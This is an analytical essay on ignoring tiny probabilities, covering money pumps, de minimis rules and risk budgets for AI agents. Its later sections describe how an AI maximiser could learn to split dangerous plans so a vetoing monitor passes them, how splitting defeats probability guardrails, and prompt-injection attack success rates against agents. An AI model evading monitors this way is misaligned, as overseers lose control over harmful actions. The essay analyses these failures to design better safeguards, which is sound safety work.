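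Tie-breaking rules need a separate test. Barrington describes two brain implants for depression. Each would cure the patient in one of two equally likely cases, depending on the patient's genes. There is also a 0.002 chance that either implant would paralyse the patient, and in that case only the second would cure the depression. The second is clearly the better choice. But an agent that ignores the 0.002 chance rates the implants equally, and a dominance check doesn't break the tie, because each implant is better in some case. Full expected utility breaks the tie if paralysis is a finite harm. If causing paralysis violates an absolute duty and counts as infinitely bad, full expected utility also ranks the implants equally.

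Ignoring a possibility for one purpose can also distort other choices. Suppose you have promised not to play the trumpet when your housemate is home, which happens on one random night a year. You ignore chances below 1 in 350, so you play. A rich friend then offers you a bet that pays you $1 billion if the housemate is home and costs you one cent if not. The bet is worth about $2.7 million on average, but you treat the chance of winning as zero, so you see a certain loss of one cent and refuse. You would also accept the more dangerous opposite bet, taking one cent in return for a promise to pay $1 billion if the housemate is home.

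You might ignore the chance that your housemate is home when deciding whether to play, but count it when deciding whether to bet. Barrington blocks this by combining the two choices. You have a gold trumpet and a silver one, and playing the gold one counts as accepting your friend's bet. If you ignore the chance that your housemate is home, playing the gold trumpet costs you a cent for nothing. If you count it and your promise is absolute, you may not play either trumpet. So you never play the gold one, even though doing so is the same as playing the silver one and taking an excellent bet.

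Barrington's own proposal is to rule out any act that carries too great a risk of violating a duty, then choose among the rest by expected value. Unlike with a cutoff, smaller risks still count under this limit, so the doctor picks the clear dose. But the proposal doesn't stop a mugger who promises enormous benefits, because a tiny chance of a benefit keeps its full expected value.

### Kosonen's money pump

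An agent can also fail by paying for something it could have kept for free. Kosonen shows how this can happen to an agent that breaks the independence axiom. Under the axiom, an agent that prefers A to B should still prefer A when both are mixed with the same chance of C. The reason is that if C comes up, the choice between A and B makes no difference, and if it doesn't, the agent would rather have A.

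The pump uses the same gamble that led the ranking rules to break the axiom. A is nothing for certain, B is an even chance of gaining $1 or losing $1,000,000, and C is $1 for certain. The agent prefers A to B, but tail discounting with a cutoff of 0.01 reverses this preference when C has a 98 percent chance of coming up instead:

| Mixture | What is left after removing 0.01 from each end | Value |
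|---|---|---|
| 2% A, 98% C | 0.01 chance of $0, 0.97 chance of $1 | 98.98 cents |
| 2% B, 98% C | 0.98 chance of $1 | 100 cents |

To exploit this, a trader first gives the agent a ticket for the mixture that contains B. A machine will draw a ball, which has a 2 percent chance of being red. If the ball isn't red, the ticket pays $1. If it is, a coin toss decides whether the agent gains $1 or loses $1,000,000.

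1. Before the draw, the trader offers to swap the ticket for one that pays a cent less in every case.
2. If the agent refuses and the ball is red, the trader offers to cancel the coin toss, so that the agent neither gains nor loses.

The agent foresees that if the ball is red, it will face a 50 percent chance of losing $1,000,000, which is far above its cutoff, so it will cancel. Refusing the first offer therefore amounts to holding the mixture with A, worth 98.98 cents. Accepting gives it the mixture with B minus a cent, worth 99 cents, so it accepts. Yet if it had refused both offers, it would have kept the original ticket, which pays a cent more whatever happens.

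The agent has lost a cent and, more seriously, has paid to give up its chance to cancel the toss. It therefore keeps a 1 percent chance of losing $1,000,000, an expected loss of about $10,000.

Barrett describes a related case in which an agent pays to avoid free information. Two boxes are both winners with probability 0.1 and both losers otherwise. If they are winners, Risky has an even chance of containing $1,000,000 or nothing, and Safe contains $1,000. If they are losers, Risky contains $20 and Safe contains $10. With a cutoff of 0.05, the agent ignores the best 5% and worst 5% of the probability for each box, which leaves Risky worth $20 and Safe worth $65. But once the agent learns whether the boxes are winners, it prefers Risky either way. It foresees this and pays to take Safe at once, although it could have waited and taken Safe for free.

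### Ways out of the pump

A myopic agent takes whatever looks best now, without considering what it will do later. It refuses the trader's first offer because its ticket looks better than the same ticket minus a cent, and it cancels the toss if the ball is red. This avoids Kosonen's pump, but the trader can reverse it. The agent starts with the mixture containing A, and the trader offers the mixture containing B for a cent. The agent accepts, because 99 cents is more than 98.98. If the ball is red, it then swaps the coin toss for nothing. In every case, it ends up with what it had at the start, minus a cent.

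Myopia can also lead an agent to take long shots that a cutoff should rule out. Kosonen supposes a cutoff just below 0.01 and offers the agent a 0.01 chance of $10, with a loss of one cent otherwise. If it wins, it can exchange the $10 for a 0.01 chance of $10,000, with a loss of $10 otherwise. If it wins again, it can exchange the $10,000 for a 0.01 chance of $10 million, with a loss of $10,000 otherwise. Each offer looks good when it comes, so the agent accepts them all. Together, they give it a one-in-a-million chance of $10 million and an almost certain loss. Further offers can make the final prize as improbable as we like.

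A resolute agent makes a plan and sticks to it. It could plan to refuse both of the trader's offers and keep the original ticket. But if the ball is red, it then has to go through with the coin toss, risking $1,000,000 to win $1, when it could walk away. Defenders of resolute choice say that a good plan can justify an act that would be foolish by itself. Kosonen thinks this act is too foolish for any plan to justify. Under stochastic discounting with a cutoff of 0.02, the agent would still prefer the original ticket even if it carried a 0.0199 chance of the loss. After a red ball, the agent would then have to accept a 99.5 percent chance of losing $1,000,000 for a 0.5 percent chance of winning $1.

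Under self-regulation, an agent avoids, if possible, any option that will lead it to follow a plan it wouldn't have chosen at the start. Here the agent would choose the plan of refusing both offers. But if it accepts the first offer, it pays a cent, and if it refuses, it will later cancel the toss. It wouldn't have chosen either plan at the start, so self-regulation gives no guidance.

Kosonen also considers a narrower rule, which only forbids paying more for a plan than the agent has to. An agent with this rule refuses the first offer and cancels the toss after a red ball, which is what most people would advise. Kosonen objects that the agent ranks this result below paying the cent, so forbidding only the payment is arbitrary. The trader can also evade the rule by offering a ticket with a very slightly different chance of a red ball. The new ticket isn't the old one minus a cent, so the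 rule doesn't apply and the agent pays.

### Lundgren and Stefánsson against *de minimis* rules

A regulator with no interest in betting may still want a cutoff to save time. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that even this modest use fails, because whether a risk is negligible depends on how many people bear it. Among 8 billion people, a lifetime risk of death of 10^-12 each means 0.008 expected deaths. In a population of 10^20, the same risk means 100 million. The cutoff therefore has to depend on context, and someone has to choose that context.

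Suppose a chemical gives each person a 1 in a million chance of death, and a country has 1,000 towns of 10,000 people. Each town has about a 1 percent chance of at least one death. If every town ignores risks below 2 percent, they all ignore the chemical, although the country should expect ten deaths and is almost certain to have at least one. Applying the cutoff to the whole country avoids this, but then the regulator must also consider future generations and every other chemical it may later approve. The cutoff doesn't save any work if people must know the total risk to use it safely. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that a cutoff either lets people ignore a sure death or requires an analysis that nobody can carry out.

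This dilemma is a serious problem for cutoffs high enough to be useful. It is weaker against a cutoff of 1.5/10^100, because all the risks humanity ignored in a century of decisions would still have a negligible combined probability. But almost no risk regulators face is that small, so such a cutoff would hardly save any time.

Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) report in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* that Aven and Seif defend the principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". This defence has some force, because a regulator who skips trivial risks and occasionally checks their total may prevent more deaths than one who tries to analyse everything. But it justifies the cutoff only as a way to save time, so the regulator should lower the cutoff whenever analysis becomes faster.

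Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that a cutoff violates dominance. An analyst who uses one might rank two playground paints equally, although one slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a very rare condition. Breaking ties by expected utility answers this objection. It doesn't answer their further point that a precaution against a risk below the cutoff can be cheap enough to be worth taking, as it was for the doctor who could avoid the pink vaccine for a cent.

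Martin Smith's cutoff for abnormal events is meant to improve on a cutoff for improbable ones. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, reply that the most abnormal risks can be the worst. Radon, a radioactive gas, is normal in some areas, but an extreme concentration is abnormal even there. Smith's rule could therefore allow people to ignore the extreme concentration while guarding against the ordinary one. Addison's disease is also abnormal, but it can kill if untreated, and treatment is cheap. Smith can set the threshold strictly enough to include any such case, but Lundgren and Stefánsson object that a threshold chosen case by case doesn't help anyone decide. Smith responds to their objections in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* and outlines ways to modify or develop the theory.

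### How much incoherence matters

On the strictest view, any violation of the axioms shows that an agent is irrational. The essay *On The Independence Axiom* describes the standard argument that agents who violate the axioms let others turn them into money pumps, which nobody wants to be. A defender of cutoffs might reply that Kosonen's agent never really had the option of keeping its ticket, because it was always going to cancel the toss. Kosonen answers that the pump tests the agent's preferences. An agent with better preferences could have kept the ticket, so it doesn't matter whether a trader ever appears.

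Even on this view, some violations are worse than others. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson finds compelling money-pump arguments for completeness (the agent can compare any two options), transitivity and independence, but a weaker case for continuity. A cutoff also violates continuity. An agent whose chance of winning a large prize is just below the cutoff will pay a fixed sum to raise that chance by a tiny amount. Kosonen finds this less worrying because the agent at least gets a better chance of the prize in return.

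On a more tolerant view, a flaw doesn't matter much if no realistic series of choices would expose it. For Kosonen's pump, this depends on the cutoff. To take a given sum from an agent that uses tail discounting, the trader has to put at stake a prize or a loss at least as large as roughly that sum divided by the cutoff:

| Cutoff | Stake needed to take one cent |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100, as in the example | about $1 |
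| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | about $100 |
| 1 in 10^15 (roughly Monton's) | about $10 trillion |
| 1.5/10^100 | about $7 × 10^97 |

Anyone with $100 could therefore exploit an agent with Buffon's cutoff, but no trader could profit from an agent with Monton's. So the tolerant view is reasonable for very low cutoffs, at least where exploitation is concerned.

Kosonen thinks the preferences would be unreasonable even if nobody could exploit them. If the agent could commit before the draw to going through with the coin toss, it would, however large the possible loss. But a defender can reply that a cutoff is meant to ignore improbable losses of any size. Kosonen acknowledges that some will see the charge of irrationality as begging the question. The example is most damaging when the cutoff is 0.01, because few people would ignore a 1 percent chance of losing $1,000,000.

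Giving up the cutoff doesn't guarantee coherence either. Tarsney's pump uses games like the St. Petersburg game to exploit an agent that maximises expected utility with no upper limit on utility. In Barrett's version, the agent first pays a little to trade its game for a slightly better one. Once the agent has won a prize, the trader can charge any finite price to swap that prize for the old game. Barrett considers this worse than the pumps against cutoffs, which take a limited amount.

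Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, uses similar games to show that two attractive principles conflict. One is stochastic dominance. The other is separability, which says that adding the same distant lives to two options shouldn't change which is better. Game W is a St. Petersburg game that creates happy lives instead of paying dollars. Games X and Y use the same flips and one extra coin:

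| Extra coin | X creates | Y creates | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 life | twice W's lives, minus 1 | twice W's lives |
| Tails | twice W's lives, minus 1 | 1 life | twice W's lives |

X has a 1/2 chance of creating one life, a 1/4 chance of three, a 1/8 chance of seven, and so on. W creates one more life at each of these probabilities, so by stochastic dominance W is better than X, and it is better than Y for the same reason. By separability, W here and another W in a distant galaxy must then be better than X here and Y there. But as the last column shows, both pairs create the same number of lives however the coins land. An agent that places no limit on the value of additional lives therefore has to give up one of the principles, whether or not it has a cutoff. Expected utility, taken literally, violates stochastic dominance, because it assigns W and X the same infinite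 value.

This weakens Wilkinson's complaint that opponents of fanaticism must care about ancient Egypt, since fanatics who keep stochastic dominance sometimes have to care about distant events too. Fanatics can reply that their troubles arise only in games with infinitely many outcomes, while cutoffs cause trouble with a coin and a coloured ball. Barrett answers that nobody can rule out that an ancient Egyptian or distant alien once played a St. Petersburg game, so a principle restricted to finite cases never applies in practice. This is a good answer about separability, but it doesn't make the two kinds of pump equally practical, because nobody can offer a real St. Petersburg game with unlimited prizes. Russell doesn't settle whether fanaticism is true, and concludes that "all of the consistent views that emerge are very strange".

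An agent with bounded utility can avoid all these pumps but, as in Tarsney's example of extinction risk, may still favour long shots. In a more extreme example from Barrett, an agent is almost certain that the world contains 10^10 happy people, but there is a 10^-18 chance that it is alone. It must choose between an act that creates 10^60 more happy lives if those people exist and an act that creates one more if it is alone. Suppose each extra life halves the distance to the upper limit of utility. If the 10^10 people exist, utility is already so close to the limit that 10^60 more lives add almost nothing, so the agent chooses the 10^-18 chance of creating one.

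## Building a cutoff into an AI system

The LessWrong commenter thought a designer could accept an incoherent cutoff if it kept an AI from intervening too much. Many systems already have a cutoff, whether or not their designers know it, because computers can't store or sample every small probability.

### Cutoffs that nobody chose

Computers usually store probabilities as floating-point numbers, which consist of some digits and an exponent. The smallest positive number in the common 32-bit format is about 1.4/10^45. A program using this format rounds both 1/10^100 and 2/10^100 to zero, so it ignores all of the commenter's risks. The 64-bit format goes down to about 5/10^324, so it can store both numbers.

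The 32-bit format can also reproduce the commenter's puzzle, because it rounds any probability below about 0.7/10^45 to zero. A single risk of 1/10^45 stays above zero, but six risks of 0.5/10^45 each become zero, even though the chance that at least one of them happens is up to three times as high.

Even a 64-bit program can round tiny risks to zero if the programmer picks the wrong formula. Just below 1, the numbers it can store are about 1/10^16 apart, so it stores 1 − 1/10^100 as exactly 1. If six independent risks each have probability p = 1/10^100, the formula for the chance that at least one occurs, 1 − (1 − p)^6, then gives zero, whereas adding the six probabilities gives 6/10^100. Programmers can also store the logarithm of each probability. The natural logarithm of 1/10^100 is about −230, which is easy to store.

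Sampling creates a different kind of cutoff. Many planning programs estimate risk by simulating possible futures. A planner that simulates 1,000 futures has about a 0.1 percent chance of simulating an event with a probability of 1 in a million, so it nearly always treats the event as impossible. When the event does appear in a simulation, the planner estimates its probability at 1 in 1,000, a thousand times too high, and may take drastic precautions.

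Splitting a risk into several smaller ones doesn't change this planner's chance of sampling it. If the one-in-a-million disaster can happen in six different ways, a simulated future counts as a disaster whichever way it happens, so the chance that the planner samples one is still 0.1 percent. Sampling therefore works like a blurred cutoff on the combined risk, while rounding in the 32-bit format works like a sharp cutoff on each item separately.

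Drawing more samples lowers the cutoff only slowly. A designer who sees no failures in N independent trials can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/N. Showing that a rate is below 1 in a billion would take about 3 billion trials without a failure.

Importance sampling is more efficient. The planner simulates the dangerous event more often than it would really occur and gives each occurrence less weight. For example, it could make a one-in-a-million event appear in a tenth of its simulations and count each appearance as 1/100,000 of an event. According to *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), researchers have used this technique to estimate a language model's chance of producing harmful output more efficiently than direct sampling. The technique works only if researchers know roughly which conditions lead to the event.

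### The commenter's reasons for a cutoff

The commenter spoke of risks as worth or not worth an AI's processing power, so one possible reason for a cutoff is to save that power. A cutoff saves little if the AI has to work out each risk's probability before ignoring the risk, but much more if the AI builds scenarios one event at a time. Adding an event to a scenario can't raise its probability, so once a scenario falls below the cutoff, the AI can drop it and every longer scenario that begins with it.

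A cutoff can make an AI drop too many possible futures. Suppose each move in a plan has 100 equally likely results. After five moves there are 10 billion possible futures, each with a probability of 1 in 10 billion. An AI that drops every future with a probability below 1 in a billion would drop all of them.

The commenter also worried about unwelcome intervention, such as an AI that slaps people in case they consider running a future version of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. A cutoff of 1.5/10^100 would hardly help, because an AI that puts no limit on the stakes will still slap someone to prevent a 1 in 10^50 chance of a large enough disaster. Stopping most of the slaps requires a far higher cutoff, and the risks it ignores can add up to something serious. It would be simpler to limit the slaps directly, for example by making the AI warn people and leave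 the decision to them.

A cutoff restrains an AI whose job is to prevent other people's accidents, but it can make an AI intervene more when the AI's own actions are risky. Suppose a software agent ignores any chance below 1 in 100,000 that a command will delete a customer's records. If it runs a million commands that each carry a risk of 1 in 200,000, it will delete records about five times on average. The commenter's argument for an AI that does too little therefore doesn't support giving this agent a cutoff.

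The remaining reason was oscillation. The commenter pointed out that nobody sets an air conditioner to hold a room's temperature to 99.999 percent accuracy. If a heater switched both on and off at exactly 20°C, every small fluctuation would flip it and wear it out. Control engineers prevent this with a dead band, a range in which the controller makes no change. A heater set to 20°C might switch on at 19.5°C and off at 20.5°C.

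An AI could treat risks the same way, starting to guard against a risk when its probability estimate rises above 2/10^100 and stopping when the estimate falls below 1/10^100. Its behaviour then wouldn't change as the estimate drifted between 1.4/10^100 and 1.6/10^100, whereas a single cutoff of 1.5/10^100 would make it start and stop repeatedly. Avoiding this oscillation is a reason to have two thresholds, but it doesn't justify ignoring tiny risks, because an expected-utility maximiser could also use a dead band, around the probability at which a precaution becomes worth taking.

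A dead band makes behaviour depend on history. At 20°C the heater may be on or off, depending on whether the room has been warming or cooling. Two AIs with the same evidence could likewise treat a risk of 1.5/10^100 differently. This does little harm in a heater, and the commenter is right on this point that a designer can accept it, though a philosopher might call it incoherent. A dead band also gives an agent with a vague cutoff a settled way to act in borderline cases.

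The heater also avoids the adding-up problem. If the room loses 0.1°C a minute, the heater stays off for the first few minutes but comes on once the losses add up to about half a degree, because it measures the temperature rather than the latest change. A heater that checked each minute's loss against a cutoff of 0.2°C would never come on, and the room would freeze. An AI that checks the risk of each action separately can likewise let small risks add up to a large one.

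### A risk budget for the whole plan

Engineers who plan routes for robots and aircraft can use a chance constraint, which requires the probability of failure not to exceed a set limit. If the limit applies to each step separately, a long plan can still be dangerous. For example, a limit of 0.1 percent per step allows a plan with 6,000 steps at that level of risk, which is almost certain to fail if the risks are independent.

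A constraint on the whole plan limits the chance that any step fails. This can be hard to calculate when the steps affect one another, so engineers often use the union bound. For two possible failures, A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) ≤ P(A) + P(B)

because the probability subtracted can't be negative. We can then treat "A or B" as a single event and add a third failure in the same way, and so on. For six steps,

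P(at least one failure) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p₆

A planner can keep the risk of a six-step plan within 0.6 percent by limiting the risk of each step to 0.1 percent. This works whether or not the failures are linked.

The bound is nearly exact when the risks are small and independent. Six independent risks of 0.1 percent give a total of 0.5985 percent, compared with a bound of 0.6 percent. If one software bug would make all six steps fail together, the total is only 0.1 percent, and the planner is six times as cautious as it needs to be.

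Equal shares can also rule out a good plan, since some steps are unavoidably riskier than others. The planner can instead let the steps draw on one shared budget:

| Rule | Six steps of 0.1% | One step of 0.35%, five of 0.05% | Twelve steps of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% for each step | allow | reject | allow |
| 0.6% in total, equal shares | allow | reject | reject |
| 0.6% in total, shared | allow | allow | reject |

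The per-step rule rejects the middle plan but allows the last one, which is about twice as risky. This is the same puzzle the commenter raised, and the shared budget removes it.

An agent can also limit the total probability of the risks it ignores. With a limit of 1.5/10^100, it can't ignore the single risk of 2/10^100, and it can ignore only one of the six risks of 1/10^100. If it meets the six one at a time, it ignores the first and acts on the other five, although all six are alike. That is arbitrary, but the total it ignores never exceeds the limit, and dividing a risk into smaller ones doesn't change its total probability.

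The designer still has to decide when the budget resets. If every task has its own budget, an agent can divide one task into six and get six budgets. If the budget resets every minute, the agent is like the guard who ignored the risk of extinction one minute at a time. The budget has to cover something the agent can't multiply, such as a calendar year or the whole time a company runs the system. Once the agent has used up the budget, it must stop taking risks, even small, worthwhile ones.

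### Checking what the cutoff leaves out

Nuclear risk analysts apply a cutoff to each item but then check the total. To estimate how often a reactor's core might be damaged, they list combinations of failures that would damage it, such as a power cut followed by the failure of two backup generators. A plant can have too many combinations to analyse, so their software drops each one whose estimated frequency is below a truncation limit.

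The analysts then lower the limit, usually by a factor of ten, and run the calculation again. If the total hardly changes, they conclude that the dropped combinations don't matter much. The American standard for these studies suggests continuing until the changes are shrinking and the last one is below 5 percent. For an imaginary plant, the results might be:

| Truncation limit (per year) | Estimated core damage (per year) | Change |
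|---|---|---|
| 1/10^9 | 2.00/10^5 | |
| 1/10^10 | 2.30/10^5 | 15% |
| 1/10^11 | 2.40/10^5 | 4.3% |
| 1/10^12 | 2.42/10^5 | 0.8% |

The analysts could stop at 1/10^11. They have shown that the answer barely depends on where they put the cutoff, which is a good reply to anyone who asks why it isn't ten times higher or lower. This doesn't show that each dropped combination should be ignored.

The same check would reveal the fault in the commenter's example. Suppose an agent faces all seven risks, and they are mutually exclusive. With a limit of 1.5/10^100, the agent keeps only the single risk, for a total of 2/10^100. With a limit ten times lower, it keeps all seven, and the total rises to 8/10^100. This 300 percent increase shows that the first limit was too high.

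The check can still miss a huge number of combinations just below the lowest limit that could together matter, and it can't find failures that the analysts never thought of. Its results can also go out of date. If a pump fails once in a thousand demands, a combination that includes its failure becomes a thousand times more frequent when engineers take the pump out for repair, and may then be well above the limit that once excluded it. An AI agent changes its own situation with almost everything it does, so its designer would have to repeat the check much more often than engineers at a power station do.

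Nuclear analysts also have the advantage that every combination they list leads to the same kind of harm, so if the combinations they drop have a small total probability, the expected loss from them is also small.

### Proposals for AI agents

Researchers have proposed several ways to put a cutoff or a risk limit into an AI agent. An obvious test for each is whether the agent, or someone using it, can get past the cutoff or limit by dividing a task into steps.

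Some of these proposals respond to the fear that an expected-utility maximiser would be easy to exploit. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, argues that even a superintelligent system could have weaknesses that hardly matter in normal use but lead to obviously bad choices when an adversary exploits them. One example is a willingness to pay any price for the St. Petersburg game. A cutoff would remove this weakness but could create a similar one, because it does little harm until someone arranges risks to fall just below it.

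**Razdan's error-based cutoff.** In *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan proposes that an AI agent ignore any possibility less probable than a serious failure of its own reasoning, which might be caused by faulty hardware, corrupted software or deception. Razdan suggests that the probability of such a failure might be 1/10^10 or less for a well-designed system. If a claim is less likely than such a failure, evidence for the claim is more likely to come from the failure than from the claim being true. On this view, no evidence could make the claim worth acting on.

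This is a better reason for a cutoff than Buffon's, because it depends on a fact about the agent. But the argument would also lead the agent to reject evidence it should believe. Suppose a machine draws a 12-digit number at random and the agent reads it. Before the draw, that number had a probability of 1/10^12, a hundred times lower than the agent's chance of failure. The agent should still believe what it reads, because a failure could have produced any of 10^12 readings, and the chance of a failure that produces this one is only about 1/10^22. Razdan's argument works when a failure would produce exactly the evidence the agent sees. That is plausible for a mugger, who can say whatever makes the threat convincing, but not for most evidence.

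The rule also lets a less reliable agent ignore larger risks. An agent that fails once in a thousand decisions would ignore every risk below 1 in 1,000, although it ought to be more careful than a reliable one. Razdan suggests that a group of independent agents could use a much lower cutoff than one agent. If three such agents each have a 1/10^10 chance of failure, the chance that at least two fail together is about 3/10^20. But three copies of one model would not be independent, because they would share many of the same faults.

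This cutoff fails when a task is divided into many steps. An agent that ignores a risk of 0.5/10^10 at each of a billion steps runs a total risk of about 5 percent. Razdan leaves sequences of decisions to future work.

**Barrington's absolute limits.** In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) wants AI systems to have absolute duties, such as not killing people. To stop these duties from ruling out every slightly risky act, the system rounds the expected number of violations to the nearest multiple of a chosen number, such as 0.03. With 0.03, it treats an act with a 1 percent chance of killing one person as if it violated no duty. The 1 percent chance still counts when the system compares the permitted acts, as in Barrington's rule for the doctor.

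Because the system rounds expected violations rather than probabilities, it doesn't ignore a tiny chance of killing billions of people. It also adds up all the ways one act could kill someone before rounding, so a missile test gets the same verdict whether the missile might hit one building or several.

The rule fails when the system divides one act into many. Suppose it replaces an act that would certainly kill someone with 100 acts, each with a 1 percent chance of being the one that kills. It rounds each chance to zero and may perform them all. Barrington acknowledges this in a footnote and suggests that the rounding should take account of the risk the system has already run. One way is to round the running total, which turns the rule into a risk budget. The first act brings the total to 0.01, which rounds to zero, but the second would bring it to 0.02, which rounds to 0.03, so the system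 has to stop after the first act.

The repair matters more for an AI than in Doris's example, where the risk was split between two buildings by chance. An AI may learn to split risks because its training rewards doing so. Barrington describes a system with two parts, a maximiser that proposes acts and a vetoer that blocks those that are too risky. If the vetoer judges one act at a time, training will favour a maximiser that breaks dangerous plans into pieces small enough to pass.

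Barrington accepts another kind of incoherence. In a hypothetical case, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, but not pulling it will let many other people die. If an empty chamber is next, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. Ronnie is allowed to run a 1 percent risk of killing someone, so he ought to pull the trigger. Yet if he knew whether the next chamber was loaded, it would be wrong to pull the trigger in either case.

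This violates a standard principle of decision theory, but Barrington thinks it is reasonable for an agent that doesn't judge acts only by their results. Training wouldn't necessarily remove it either, since designers could penalise the system for taking too much risk even when things turn out well. A designer might therefore accept it, even though a decision theorist might not. The case of the 100 small acts is different because the rule allows the killing it is supposed to prevent.

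**Guardrails.** A guardrail is a separate program that checks an agent's actions before it takes them. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues study guardrails that reject an action when its estimated probability of harm is above a limit. They test these guardrails in a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options to earn rewards. If a reward is too large, the game explodes and the agent dies. Otherwise, the game lasts up to 25 steps.

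One guardrail "cheated" by using the true probability of harm. With a low enough limit, it prevented nearly all deaths, but with a limit of 10 percent per step, the agent often died. As Bengio and colleagues note, an agent that took a 10 percent risk at every step would have a 93 percent chance of dying within 25 steps. So a limit on each step can fail even when the guardrail uses the exact risks. By the union bound, a limit of 0.4 percent per step would keep the total risk over 25 steps within 10 percent.

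A real guardrail has no access to the true probabilities. One proposal is to consider several theories of how the world works and use the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory gives. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It counts a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a set fraction of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.

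This is a second cutoff, on theories instead of harms, and splitting can defeat it too. Suppose the fraction is 10 percent, a safe theory has a probability of 0.85 and a dangerous one has 0.15. The guardrail keeps both. If someone divides the dangerous theory into two versions with probabilities of 0.075 each, the guardrail drops them both and no longer accounts for the danger. The paper's mathematical guarantee requires a lower fraction when the true theory starts with a lower probability, so a careful designer would lower it after the split. But in the game, a very low fraction made the guardrail reject almost every action, which is safe but of little use and resembles the constant interference the commenter feared.

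*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a similar guardrail and suggests that it could reject a question whose premise is too improbable, especially if an answer could lead to harm. Estimates that depend on a nearly impossible premise are unreliable, and they are undefined if the premise has a probability of zero. A conventional cutoff lets the system go ahead as if the improbable thing couldn't happen, while this one makes it stop, which is the better default when doing nothing is safe.

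*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the idea, with limits at two levels. Its AI estimates probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. Before releasing an answer, the system compares the odds of harm if it answers with the odds if it doesn't, and withholds the answer if answering would raise the log odds by more than a set amount.

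This limit measures relative change, so it isn't a cutoff for tiny risks. Going from 1/10^100 to 2/10^100 counts as much as going from 1 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000. But the limit can still let risks build up. Suppose the system is allowed to double the odds of harm with each answer, starting from wherever its earlier answers left them. If the odds start at one in a million, ten answers could raise them to about one in a thousand, and twenty could make harm more likely than not.

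The paper therefore needs its separate limit on the harm from the whole deployment. It proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that exceeds this limit, because such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse, such as a person dividing a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions.

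In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested a shared budget on agents built from language models. Before each step, their system generates several possible results of the planned action and scores how dangerous each one is. It averages the worst scores, giving the most weight to the very worst, and compares the average with what remains of the budget. If the average is too high, the system tries another action, and after a few failures it gives a safe default response and stops. The system subtracts the score of every completed step from the same budget.

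The researchers attacked the agents by inserting malicious instructions into the user's request. With GPT-5.2, one of the models they tested, the attacks succeeded 69.8 percent of the time with no defence and 48.4 percent with the full system. When the researchers removed only the budget limit, the rate rose to 81.3 percent, a larger increase than removing any other part caused.

These results show that the budget limit matters, but not how much of the benefit comes from sharing the budget across steps. To find out, the researchers would have to replace the shared budget with a separate limit for each step, not just remove it. Their system usually did better than the other defences they tested, some of which check steps separately, but those defences also differ from it in other ways.

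The budget also counts danger scores rather than probabilities. Splitting an action into parts can change its total score, because nothing guarantees that the scores of the parts add up to the score of the whole. A system that generates only a few possible results for each step will also usually miss a rare disaster. Attacks on this agent still succeed almost half the time, so tiny probabilities are not yet its main problem.

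### How language models treat long odds

An agent built from a language model inherits the way that model already handles small probabilities. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested language models on Pascal's mugging itself. The closest is *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studies the St. Petersburg game.

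They described the game to 28 models and asked each for the most it would pay to play, in dollars. They asked 10 times at a setting that makes answers almost fixed and 30 times at one that lets them vary, then took each model's median answer at each setting. At the more variable setting, 26 models gave a finite price, and the median across models was $10. At the less variable setting, 25 did, and the median was $20.

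Like most people, the models would pay only a modest price for a game with infinite expected value. A follow-up test limited the game to 20 flips, with an expected value of $21. At the more variable setting, 26 models now gave answers matching that value. A model that would pay $10 for the full game and $21 for the shortened one is offering more than twice as much for the shortened game, even though it is never better than the full one.

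If we infer a cutoff from these prices, as Rethink Priorities did with Monton's, a price of $10 implies ignoring prizes with a probability below about 1 in 1,000. A price of $21 for the shortened game implies ignoring none of the prizes, not even the largest, which has a probability of about 1 in a million. So a model that gives both answers has no stable cutoff. It may have learned that people offer small sums for the famous version and calculated the expected value of the unfamiliar one.

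Huang and colleagues also told the models to imagine they were human. This moved some answers closer to human behaviour, but in 65 percent of comparisons the pattern didn't change. The models had to reply with only a number, and the researchers turned off extended reasoning for most of them, so the same models might be more consistent if they were allowed to reason before answering.

Other studies compare language models' choices with prospect theory, a psychological theory of risky choice. It holds that people often give small probabilities too much weight but sometimes ignore the very smallest. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) reports that the theory fits language models too, and *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) uses a version of it to compare reasoning models with conversational ones. But a fit at ordinary probabilities gives a designer little evidence of how a model would treat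 a probability of one in a billion. For example, *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) tests choices between gains with lotteries in which no outcome has a probability below 10 percent.

Some informal evidence comes from an undated blog post, *Heuristics when LLMs play a betting game*, which reports that Claude Sonnet 4, answering without extended reasoning, almost never switched from one bet to another until the estimated probability was around 1 in 10,000. Its bets implied a probability that was far too low, but all the models tested gave close estimates when asked for the probability directly. If this holds more widely, a designer can't find out which risks a model ignores by asking it how likely they are.
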